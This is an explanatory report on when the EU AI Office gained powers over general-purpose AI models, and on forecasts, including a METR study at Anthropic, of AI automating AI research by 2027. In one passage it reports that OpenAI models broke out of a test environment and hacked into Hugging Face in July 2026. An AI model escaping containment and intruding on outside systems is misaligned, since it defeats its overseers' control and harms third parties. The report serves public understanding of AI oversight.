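# Timing of the EU AI Office's enforcement powers and forecasts of AGI in the late 2020s

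## What is the AI Office, and why does the date of its powers matter?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises the companies behind large AI models such as those inside ChatGPT and Claude. Its authority comes from the AI Act, an EU law passed in 2024. Since August 2025 the Act has required these companies to document their models, and has required the makers of the most advanced ones to assess the dangers and report serious incidents. The Commission could not enforce these requirements until August 2026, when it gained the power to demand documents, test models and impose fines. Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research as early as 2027, which would leave the Office very little time to learn to use those powers.

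### The Act and the Office

The European Commission describes the AI Act as the world's first comprehensive AI law. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products, which it sorts by risk. It bans a few uses, such as software that reads employees' emotions at work (except for medical or safety reasons). Systems for sensitive jobs like border control count as "high-risk" and must meet safety requirements before they go on sale. Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine. According to an estimate from the time of the original proposal, 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

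The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with its own duties and supervisor. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. In practice, these are mostly foreign companies, because Europe has no developer at the front of the field, as The Next Web's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) pointed out.

The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, some months before the Act became law, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The Office is part of DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, according to the law firm Steptoe, so it is not an independent agency like those that supervise banks or medicines in many countries. The amended Act, reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines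 the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every mention of the Office as a mention of the Commission. The Office's officials investigate, but the Commission legally imposes any fine.

The AI Office is small. At the end of July 2026 it had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

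National authorities in the 27 member states enforce much of the rest of the Act, but not its chapter on general-purpose models. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 88*, the Commission has "exclusive powers" over that chapter and must entrust the work to the AI Office. Lawmakers wanted to make the best use of "centralised Union expertise and synergies at Union level", according to the Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 162*). In other words, few companies build these models and few people know how to test them, so it would make little sense to spread those people over 27 capitals.

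Experience with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also supports centralising enforcement. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that dividing GDPR enforcement among national authorities has slowed it, and critics complain that some authorities are inconsistent and short of resources. Member states have also been slow to implement the AI Act. Citing a European Parliament briefing, 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. The drawback of centralisation is that no second enforcer can step in if the Office is slow or overloaded. National authorities can ask the Office to investigate, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to it, but neither can take over the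 case.

### Which models and which companies

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of different tasks, and can be built into many different products. Such a model is a component of a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines a model, which produces the answers, with an interface and other parts.

The legal definition contains no number, so the Commission has supplied one in its guidelines. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and training a model with a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on a large body of data takes roughly 10^23 of them. A model above this threshold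 may still be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough.

A model with systemic risk is a general-purpose model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The concern is large-scale harm to public health, security or society as a whole. According to The Next Web, Commission guidance lists four such risks: help with biological attacks, loss of control over a model, offensive hacking and mass manipulation.

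Capability is hard to measure, but the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed in July 2026, amended the Act and, among other things, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It did not change the threshold, which is still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

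A provider can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that its model is less capable than the amount of computation suggests, but it must meet the extra duties until the Commission agrees. Pointing to good safeguards generally doesn't help, because the classification depends on the risks the model would present without them. The Commission can also apply the classification to a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel that advises it.

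Computation is a crude measure of a model's ability, but a company can estimate it before a large training run begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Better methods let developers get more ability out of the same computation, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a worse guide to ability. The lawmakers foresaw this and told the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary.

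Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed for it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. An employer that buys chatbot licences for its staff is not a provider. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

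Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Releasing it as a free public download can count. Many of the Act's deadlines run from this event, so the definition of a new model matters. The Commission treats all versions that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of data) as a single model. A product released under a new name may therefore legally be the same model as an earlier one. If the original reached the EU market before 2 August 2025, its provider has until August 2027 to comply, even for a version released today. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether this applies, because it can depend on technical details of the training that companies keep private.

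The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that sets out one way to meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it in consultation with companies and others. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while a more extensive chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk. A company that does not sign the code has the same legal duties and must persuade the Commission that it meets them another way.

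Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories, and the European Commission's September 2026 list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation. The trade publication TechInformed noted that the first list contained no Chinese companies, and the September 2026 list did not include DeepSeek or Moonshot, two of China's best-known developers. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and warned other companies to expect more questions.

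### Duties that apply and duties that can be enforced

Suppose a town introduces a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour in August, but the police can't stop cars or issue fines until the following August. Driving at 50 is illegal from the first day, and many drivers will slow down because they respect the rule or know the police are coming. Until the police get their powers, though, they can only ask the remaining drivers to slow down.

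The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission says that from then until August 2026, the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they handled risk. The Commission had also promised that if a signatory of the Code had not yet carried out all its commitments, it would assume good faith and help the signatory catch up.

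How much changes when the powers take effect is debatable. The Commission plays down the change, saying that dialogue remains its first choice and that it may use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described a clearer change when she answered a question about the Office's capacity. The news agency Agence Europe quoted her as saying that, from August 2026, requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory".

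The difference is easiest to see in access to models. According to The Next Web, in the months before August 2026 the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. At the time, providers could refuse without penalty. Now a refusal can lead to a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same ceiling as for a breach of the main duties. The possibility of such a fine is likely to affect even friendly talks. The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against any provider by early December 2026, although Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month.

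### Why 2027 matters

Discussions of rapid AI progress often focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, but there is no agreed test for it, so two people who agree entirely about what a model can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI. Narrower milestones are therefore easier to compare with a legal calendar, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has defined two useful ones. An Automated Coder is AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

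Some forecasters think AI will automate AI research in 2027 or soon after, and that its abilities will then grow very quickly because each generation of models would speed up work on the next. Others expect this in the 2030s or later. The first full calendar year of EU enforcement is also 2027. If the earlier forecasts are right, this rapid growth could come while the AI Office is still working out how to use its powers, before it has received and checked reports, tested a model, issued a binding decision and defended one in court.

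For people who expect fast progress, the duty to report may matter more than the fines. If AI takes over AI research, it will happen first inside a handful of companies, quite possibly with models the public has never used. Without a duty to report, governments would find out only when a company chose to announce it, and by then they might have little time to respond.

A small preview came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The public learned of it from Hugging Face's blog on 16 July and from OpenAI's a few days later (Hendrix, 2026, *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*). Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, said that almost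 everything known about the break-in came from the company responsible for it, even though Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently.

Benifei's remark does not show whether the AI Office was also uninformed, since OpenAI could have sent it a confidential report that members of Parliament never saw. OpenAI already had to report serious incidents to the Office that July, but for about two more weeks the Office had no power to make the company answer its questions.

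## When does each obligation and each power take effect?

Nearly all the dates in the AI Act come from two articles. Article 113 sets a general starting date of 2 August 2026 and lists the parts of the Act that start earlier or later. Article 111 gives extra time for products already on sale. The table shows the dates that matter for general-purpose models and the main dates for high-risk systems.

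| Date | What takes effect | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with no duties yet | Article 113 |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first bans on certain uses of AI | Chapters I and II |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers; Commission decisions on which models carry systemic risk | Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to demand information, test models and order changes | Articles 88 to 94 |
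| 2 August 2026 | Fines for model providers | Article 101 |
| 10 August 2026 | Detailed rules of procedure for testing and fines | Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 | Article 111(3) |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in sensitive uses | Article 113(c)(i) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | Article 113(c)(ii) |
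| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the Commission to review the AI Office's powers and resources | Article 112(5) |

### How Article 113 produces the one-year gap

The gap between duties and enforcement results from Article 113, which lists several parts of the Act that apply early, from 2 August 2025. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, on ai-act-law.eu, reproduces the amended text. The list includes Chapter V, which contains model providers' duties, and Chapter XII, on penalties, "with the exception of Article 101", which allows the Commission to fine model providers. Chapter IX, which contains the Commission's powers to investigate providers, is not on the list, so those powers took effect on the general date, 2 August 2026.

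In the meantime, the Commission had one formal power under Chapter V, which was to classify a model as carrying systemic risk and to reject a provider's argument that its model does not. It could make these decisions from August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). But it could not yet use Article 91 to make a provider hand over further documents that might support such a decision.

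Lawmakers explained why the duties start early but not why fines wait. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act*, the Act's preamble justifies the early start by the rapid development and adoption of general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines offer a practical reason for delaying fines: providers might be unable to carry out every measure immediately. The guidelines also note that external testing of models was still a new field whose methods might be inconsistent.

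This argument has some merit. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, only 15 days before the duties began, and the Code of Practice came out the same month. The Commission wasn't ready either. It adopted its detailed rules for testing models and imposing fines on 20 July 2026, and they entered into force eight days after the powers did. The 60-member scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An earlier date might have made everyone prepare faster, but full powers in August 2025 would have gone to an office that lacked most of the procedures and expert support it needed to use them.

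The longer period for earlier models was meant to give companies time to adapt models they had already released, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

### Three invented models

Suppose a company releases three models in the EU, in June 2025, October 2025 and September 2026. Each comes from its own large pre-training run, and each was trained with enough computation to count as a model with systemic risk.

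**The June 2025 model** is an earlier model, so under Article 111(3) its provider must "take the necessary steps in order to comply" by 2 August 2027. By then the provider needs to have the technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data and the safety measures for systemic risk. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *EU AI Act* (2025), gives August 2027 as the date from which the rules are enforceable for such models. The Commission does not require a provider to retrain an earlier model to undo past actions if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the provider must disclose and justify the gap.

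It is less clear whether the AI Office can do anything about the June model before August 2027. In an FAQ copied in October 2025, the European Commission (2025) wrote that the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to earlier models, which suggests that the Office cannot act before then. But Article 111(3) postpones the provider's deadline without mentioning the Commission's powers. Under Article 92, the Office may test a model to investigate systemic risks in the EU, even if it does not suspect the provider of breaking a rule. One could therefore argue that the Office may already ask for access to the June model. A fine for missing documentation would be much harder to defend, because the deadline for producing it has not passed.

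**The October 2025 model** has no such extension. Its provider must meet every obligation from the day of release, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the computation threshold. For models already in training on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected notification within two weeks of that date. For about ten months after release, the provider could ignore the Office's questions without risking a fine. On 2 August 2026, the Commission "became formally entitled" to use its powers (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)).

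**The September 2026 model** is subject to both the duties and the powers from the day of release, so it never has a period without enforcement. The duty to notify can arise earlier, while the company is still planning the training.

In January 2027 the Commission could therefore fine this company for missing documentation on its October and September models, but not on its June model, even if the June model had the most users.

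### When an update counts as a new model

The example assumes that each model comes from its own pre-training run. If the September 2026 model had been developed from the June 2025 model, it would share the June model's deadline, because the Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same run as a single model.

No amount of later work by the provider legally creates a new model. A company could take its June 2025 model, spend as much computation again on reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers), and sell the much more capable result under a new name, but it would still legally be the June model. The Commission's stricter draft guidelines would have allowed a provider's own changes to create a new model, but the final version applies the computation test only to other companies that modify the model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission*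 (2025).

The deadline for the same extra training can therefore depend on who does it. Suppose the June model is free to download and a different company does the extra training in 2026. Because that training uses more than a third of the original computation, the company becomes the provider of a new model and has duties as soon as it releases that model, although Orrick notes that these duties are limited to the modification. If the original developer does the same training, it has until August 2027 to comply. The extra training also counts towards the threshold for systemic risk, so it can move a model into the stricter category without making it a new model.

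The justification for the broad definition is that developers constantly adjust their models. If every significant adjustment counted as a new model, they would have to keep proving where one model ended and the next began. The definition also helps the regulator once the duties apply, because a provider must keep assessing a model's risks for as long as it is in use, not only at launch. A provider that keeps training on new data must also update the public summary of training data every six months, or sooner after a major change, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

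The extension depends on when a model from the training run first reached the EU market, not on when the training took place. A company that finished pre-training in May 2025 but released nothing from that run in the EU until September gets no extra time. Selling a product that contains the model also counts as placing it on the market, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*.

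The other limit is that a new large pre-training run produces a new model. Some cases are hard to classify, such as distillation, where a developer trains a model to imitate another, often larger, one. The guidelines mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it difficult to say where a model begins and ends, but they don't give a specific rule for it.

For the leading companies, the 2027 date probably matters less with each new generation of models. Any model from a new training run that first reached the EU after 2 August 2025 is already open to enforcement, and a company is unlikely to hold back a better model to keep an extension that expires in 2027. The exception would be a company that makes most of its progress by further training an older base model. Outsiders can't easily tell how many current products the extension covers, but the AI Office can ask a provider which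 models it believes qualify and why.

The guidelines are also not binding. The Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, but it can revise them, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court might decide that a product with far greater abilities than the original is a new model after all.

### Can the Commission fine companies for the first year?

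The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine companies under Article 101 only applied from August 2026. Can the Commission now fine a company for breaking the rules in the year between? In the speed limit example, this would be the police issuing a ticket in September for speeding in May, when they had no power to issue tickets.

Whether the Commission can fine a provider for a breach that began before 2 August 2026 depends partly on whether the breach is over. Suppose the provider of the October 2025 model never published its summary of the training data. It was then still breaking the rules on 2 August 2026, when Article 101 applied, so the Commission can fine it for that. The Commission announced in its guidelines that from this date it would use fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date".

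If the provider published the summary in May 2026, seven months late, the breach would have ended before the power to fine began. The law is unclear on whether the provider could still be fined.

The first argument for allowing a fine is that the conduct was already illegal. The Commission says in its guidelines that the lack of enforcement in the first year did not affect the duties. The European Commission's *Article 101* covers a provider that "infringed the relevant provisions" intentionally or negligently, and it contains no exception for earlier infringements. The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contain no such exception either. They allow a fine within five years of the conduct, or within five years of its end if it was continuous. Five years back from August 2026 covers the whole first year. The drafters could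 have excluded that year but did not. Companies also had fair warning, since the 2024 Act set out the duties, the maximum fine and the dates.

The opposing argument rests on the principle that a penalty must exist in law at the time of the offence. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier criminal penalty than the one that applied then, and EU courts have also used this principle in cases about competition fines. Lawmakers started the rest of the chapter on penalties early but expressly excluded Article 101. A company reading the Act in 2025 would have concluded that it owed the duties but could not yet be fined. Fair warning therefore also supports the company's case, because the Act gave it notice of a year without fines.

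The five-year rule is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a limitation period sets a deadline for using a power and doesn't show that the power covers conduct from before it existed. An implementing regulation could not extend Article 101 in any case. The Commission's statements might also help a company. Signatories of the Code could cite the Commission's promise to assume good faith in the first year, and its guidelines refer to providers that are not compliant on 2 August 2026, rather than to those that were not compliant earlier.

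The courts have not settled the question because they have had no such fine to review. The objection to fining a breach that ended before August 2026 seems stronger, because the Act so explicitly excluded Article 101. A fine for a breach that continued past that date looks lawful, although the parties could still argue about its size. The Commission must consider how long an infringement lasted, and a company would presumably object to counting the months before August 2026.

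It is hard to say whether some breaches fall before or after the power to fine began. If a company failed to report a serious incident in March 2026 and still hasn't reported it, the Commission could argue that the failure continues. If the company reported it late, in June 2026, the failure ended before the Commission could impose fines. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face falls within the first year, so any dispute about how promptly OpenAI reported it could raise the same question.

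The uncertainty matters less for investigations than for fines. The Commission can now ask for documents about the first year if it needs them to assess compliance, and a false answer given today would be a new offence. It can therefore find out what happened that year even if it can't punish all of it.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

Regulation 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI or the AI Omnibus, amended the Act just before enforcement began. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for many high-risk systems would otherwise have applied.

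Its main effect was to postpone those duties. High-risk systems in sensitive uses, such as recruitment or border control, now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. High-risk systems in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and toys, have until 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the delay gives time to put technical standards and other support in place. Companies had faced requirements whose details did not yet exist.

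The AI Omnibus did not change the dates for models, as the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke shows. While the proposal was under negotiation, Christoph noted that the delay for high-risk systems did not directly affect the Commission's powers over models. News that the EU had "delayed the AI Act" was therefore misleading for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

The amendment also gave the AI Office exclusive competence over certain AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to netlaw.bg's *The EU's AI Act is already changing*. It also lets the Office set up an EU-level "sandbox", a supervised environment in which companies try out AI systems. Some of this work overlaps with the supervision of models, since a company like Google both develops models and runs a search engine. But the Office's small staff will also have to divide its time between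 the two.

### Could the dates still move?

Companies and the US government both pressured the EU before the model duties began. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would make it harder for European companies to compete. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that there would be no stop-the-clock, no grace period and no pause.

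The American criticism was broader. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In August 2025, President Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he said discriminated against American technology companies. His threat extended well beyond the AI Act to taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms, so it is only indirect evidence of pressure on the model rules.

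The Commission kept its word on models but soon changed course on high-risk systems. On 19 November 2025, less than five months after Regnier's answer, it proposed the AI Omnibus (European Commission, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2025). The European Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It is hard to know how much the campaign contributed. The companies got part of the delay they had asked for, but the missing standards would have justified a delay without any lobbying.

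The EU can change the Act's dates quickly when its institutions agree, even after a firm public refusal. The AI Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. The only important date still ahead for model providers is 2 August 2027, and a proposal made in December 2026 would have to move slightly faster than the AI Omnibus to change it in time. The duties and powers that already apply are better protected, because postponing them would take away powers the Commission already has. That is a bigger political step than delaying rules that have not started.

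Pressure could also weaken enforcement without any change to the law. Under Article 101, the Commission "may" impose fines but is not required to. A Commission worried about tariffs could keep every date in the Act and open fewer cases, or open them later. Stronger powers, by contrast, would need new legislation, and the Act's review of whether the AI Office has enough powers and staff is not due until August 2028.

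## When do forecasters expect AI to take over AI research?

The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down. The AI Act's last deadline for model providers falls in August of the same year. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, meaning he thinks it is as likely to come before that year as after it. But full automation normally covers far more work than AI research, so the forecasters disagree less than their dates suggest.

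### What the milestones mean

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define the Automated Coder by a company's hypothetical choice between its software engineers and AI. The definition doesn't require the company to fire anyone, and its engineers may still be useful.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) measures the Superhuman AI Researcher against a team of the world's best researchers. This is a harder test than coding alone, because research also involves deciding which ideas are worth an experiment and working out what the results mean. An AI that coded perfectly but chose poor experiments would fail.

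The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including those unrelated to computing.

The wording of the milestones has changed a little, so dates from 2025 and 2026 are only roughly comparable. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* required the equivalent AI to do the job of the best human coder or researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The coding and research milestones also depend on what a company would do with its own models, some of them unreleased, so outsiders may not notice when the company reaches them.

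### From *AI 2027* to the August 2026 forecasts

On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

The group later added a note clarifying that 2027 was the year they had thought most likely, but that their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because a forecast can be too late by only a year or two but too early by decades. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other single year, and still think a later date more likely than not.

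Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was working on it. Other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that AI develops faster in it than in about 80% of the futures the group could imagine.

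The forecasts then shifted to later dates. When the group published a new forecasting model in December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032.

That model relied on time horizons, which are measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of coding tasks, then estimates the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. An AI with an 80% time horizon of four hours succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

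In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). The scenario's 2027 runs from 21 to 33 months after its publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which would move that year's events to between late 2027 and mid-2029. With more data, the pair raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% in July, and by August the group put it at 70 to 90%.

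By April 2026 the group was shortening its forecasts again. Kokotajlo's median moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Time horizons had kept growing fast with new models such as Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo now thought they were doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5 months, while both had previously assumed 5.5 months.

Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. This threshold is a judgement that measurement can't settle. With a doubling time of four months, lowering it brings the date forward by about six months on its own.

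The table shows the forecasters' median dates for the arrival of an Automated Coder. The August 2026 range runs from the date by which each forecaster gave a 10% chance of its arrival to the date by which they gave a 90% chance.

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 | Range in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
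| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

These three people work together and use the same model, yet in August their medians were more than two years apart. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would not arrive until after October 2070. News reports that give only the group's earliest date leave out this disagreement and uncertainty.

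### The August model in numbers

In August the group added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help. In the simplest version of the model, the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. Four doublings take it from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, which takes 20 months. The last stretch from 16 to 19 is about a quarter of a doubling, or a little over a month. In total:

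log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Twenty-one months after mid-August 2026 is May 2028. That is six months later than Kokotajlo's overall median, which is also based on time horizons, companies' revenue and a fuller version of the model.

The same formula shows which assumptions matter. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the other two.

| Assumption | Automated Coder arrives |
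|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2 | May 2029 |
| The excess doubles every 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| The excess doubles every 10 months | March 2030 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The required uplift makes little difference to the forecast date, because exponential growth soon reaches even a higher threshold. The doubling time matters much more, but it is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because one model in that period, Mythos Preview, was unusually good. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

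How much AI speeds up work today is also uncertain. In an earlier METR study, AI made people 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 times, though people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

A survey by METR (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the growth will stay so fast. Participants, who use these tools, estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. If the excess over 1 doubled every five months, as in the model, it would rise from 1 to 5.3 between March 2026 and March 2027, for a multiple of 6.3. The comparison isn't exact, since value usually rises less than speed, and METR was unsure how far to trust the answers.

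### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

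METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR was very uncertain about the size of the speedup and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

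The result depends a good deal on how one analyses the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analytical choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR suggested that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

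Once unreleased internal models are included, it is hard to maintain that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see it that way.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. At the time of the study, AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

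Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted what METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Forecasters most need to check METR's finding that there was no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

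Anthropic had been more cautious in public. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 but considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet"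 the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How METR's estimate became a forecast for 2027

Five days after METR published its study, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts are the earliest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

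From METR's figures, the group estimated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its old pace. A simple calculation gives the same result, since progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and AI's 80% share of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, which brings the pace to about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The estimate put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure.

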